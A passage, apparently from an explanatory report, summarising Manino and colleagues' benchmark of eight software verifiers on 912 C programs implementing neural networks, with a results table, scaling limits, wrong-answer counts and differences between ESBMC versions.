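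Software verifiers can avoid this gap by analysing the network's actual program code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 short C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew or had estimated the correct answer for each program in advance, and about half of the properties were false. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

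| Type of program | Programs | Correct, average over tools | Wrong, average over tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Small networks with limited slopes | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks built from logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks approximating a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Control networks from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% | 0% |
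| Probability-density networks from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows contain networks with 64 to 512 neurons, which Manino and colleagues place at the upper limit of what these tools can handle. Only CBMC solved any of them. By comparison, Manino and colleagues cite verifiers that can handle idealised networks with more than a million neurons for some properties.

The limit can be much lower for proofs. Among the tools that gave no wrong answers, ESBMC gave the most correct ones. On the networks with limited slopes, which have two main layers, it solved 10 of 18 queries when those layers had four neurons each. With 8 to 24 neurons per layer, it solved only 6 of 90, all by finding counterexamples, so it produced no proofs for these wider networks.

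CBMC solved 371 programs and ESBMC solved 162, but CBMC also gave 121 wrong answers, all of them counterexamples to properties that hold. A false counterexample is usually less dangerous than a false proof, because a user can check it by running the program. Four of the eight tools in the test gave at least one wrong answer.

The results also changed between versions of the same tool. The 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162 programs with no wrong answers. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none wrong. A scaling claim should name the version tested, since a later release may be more reliable but solve fewer queries.
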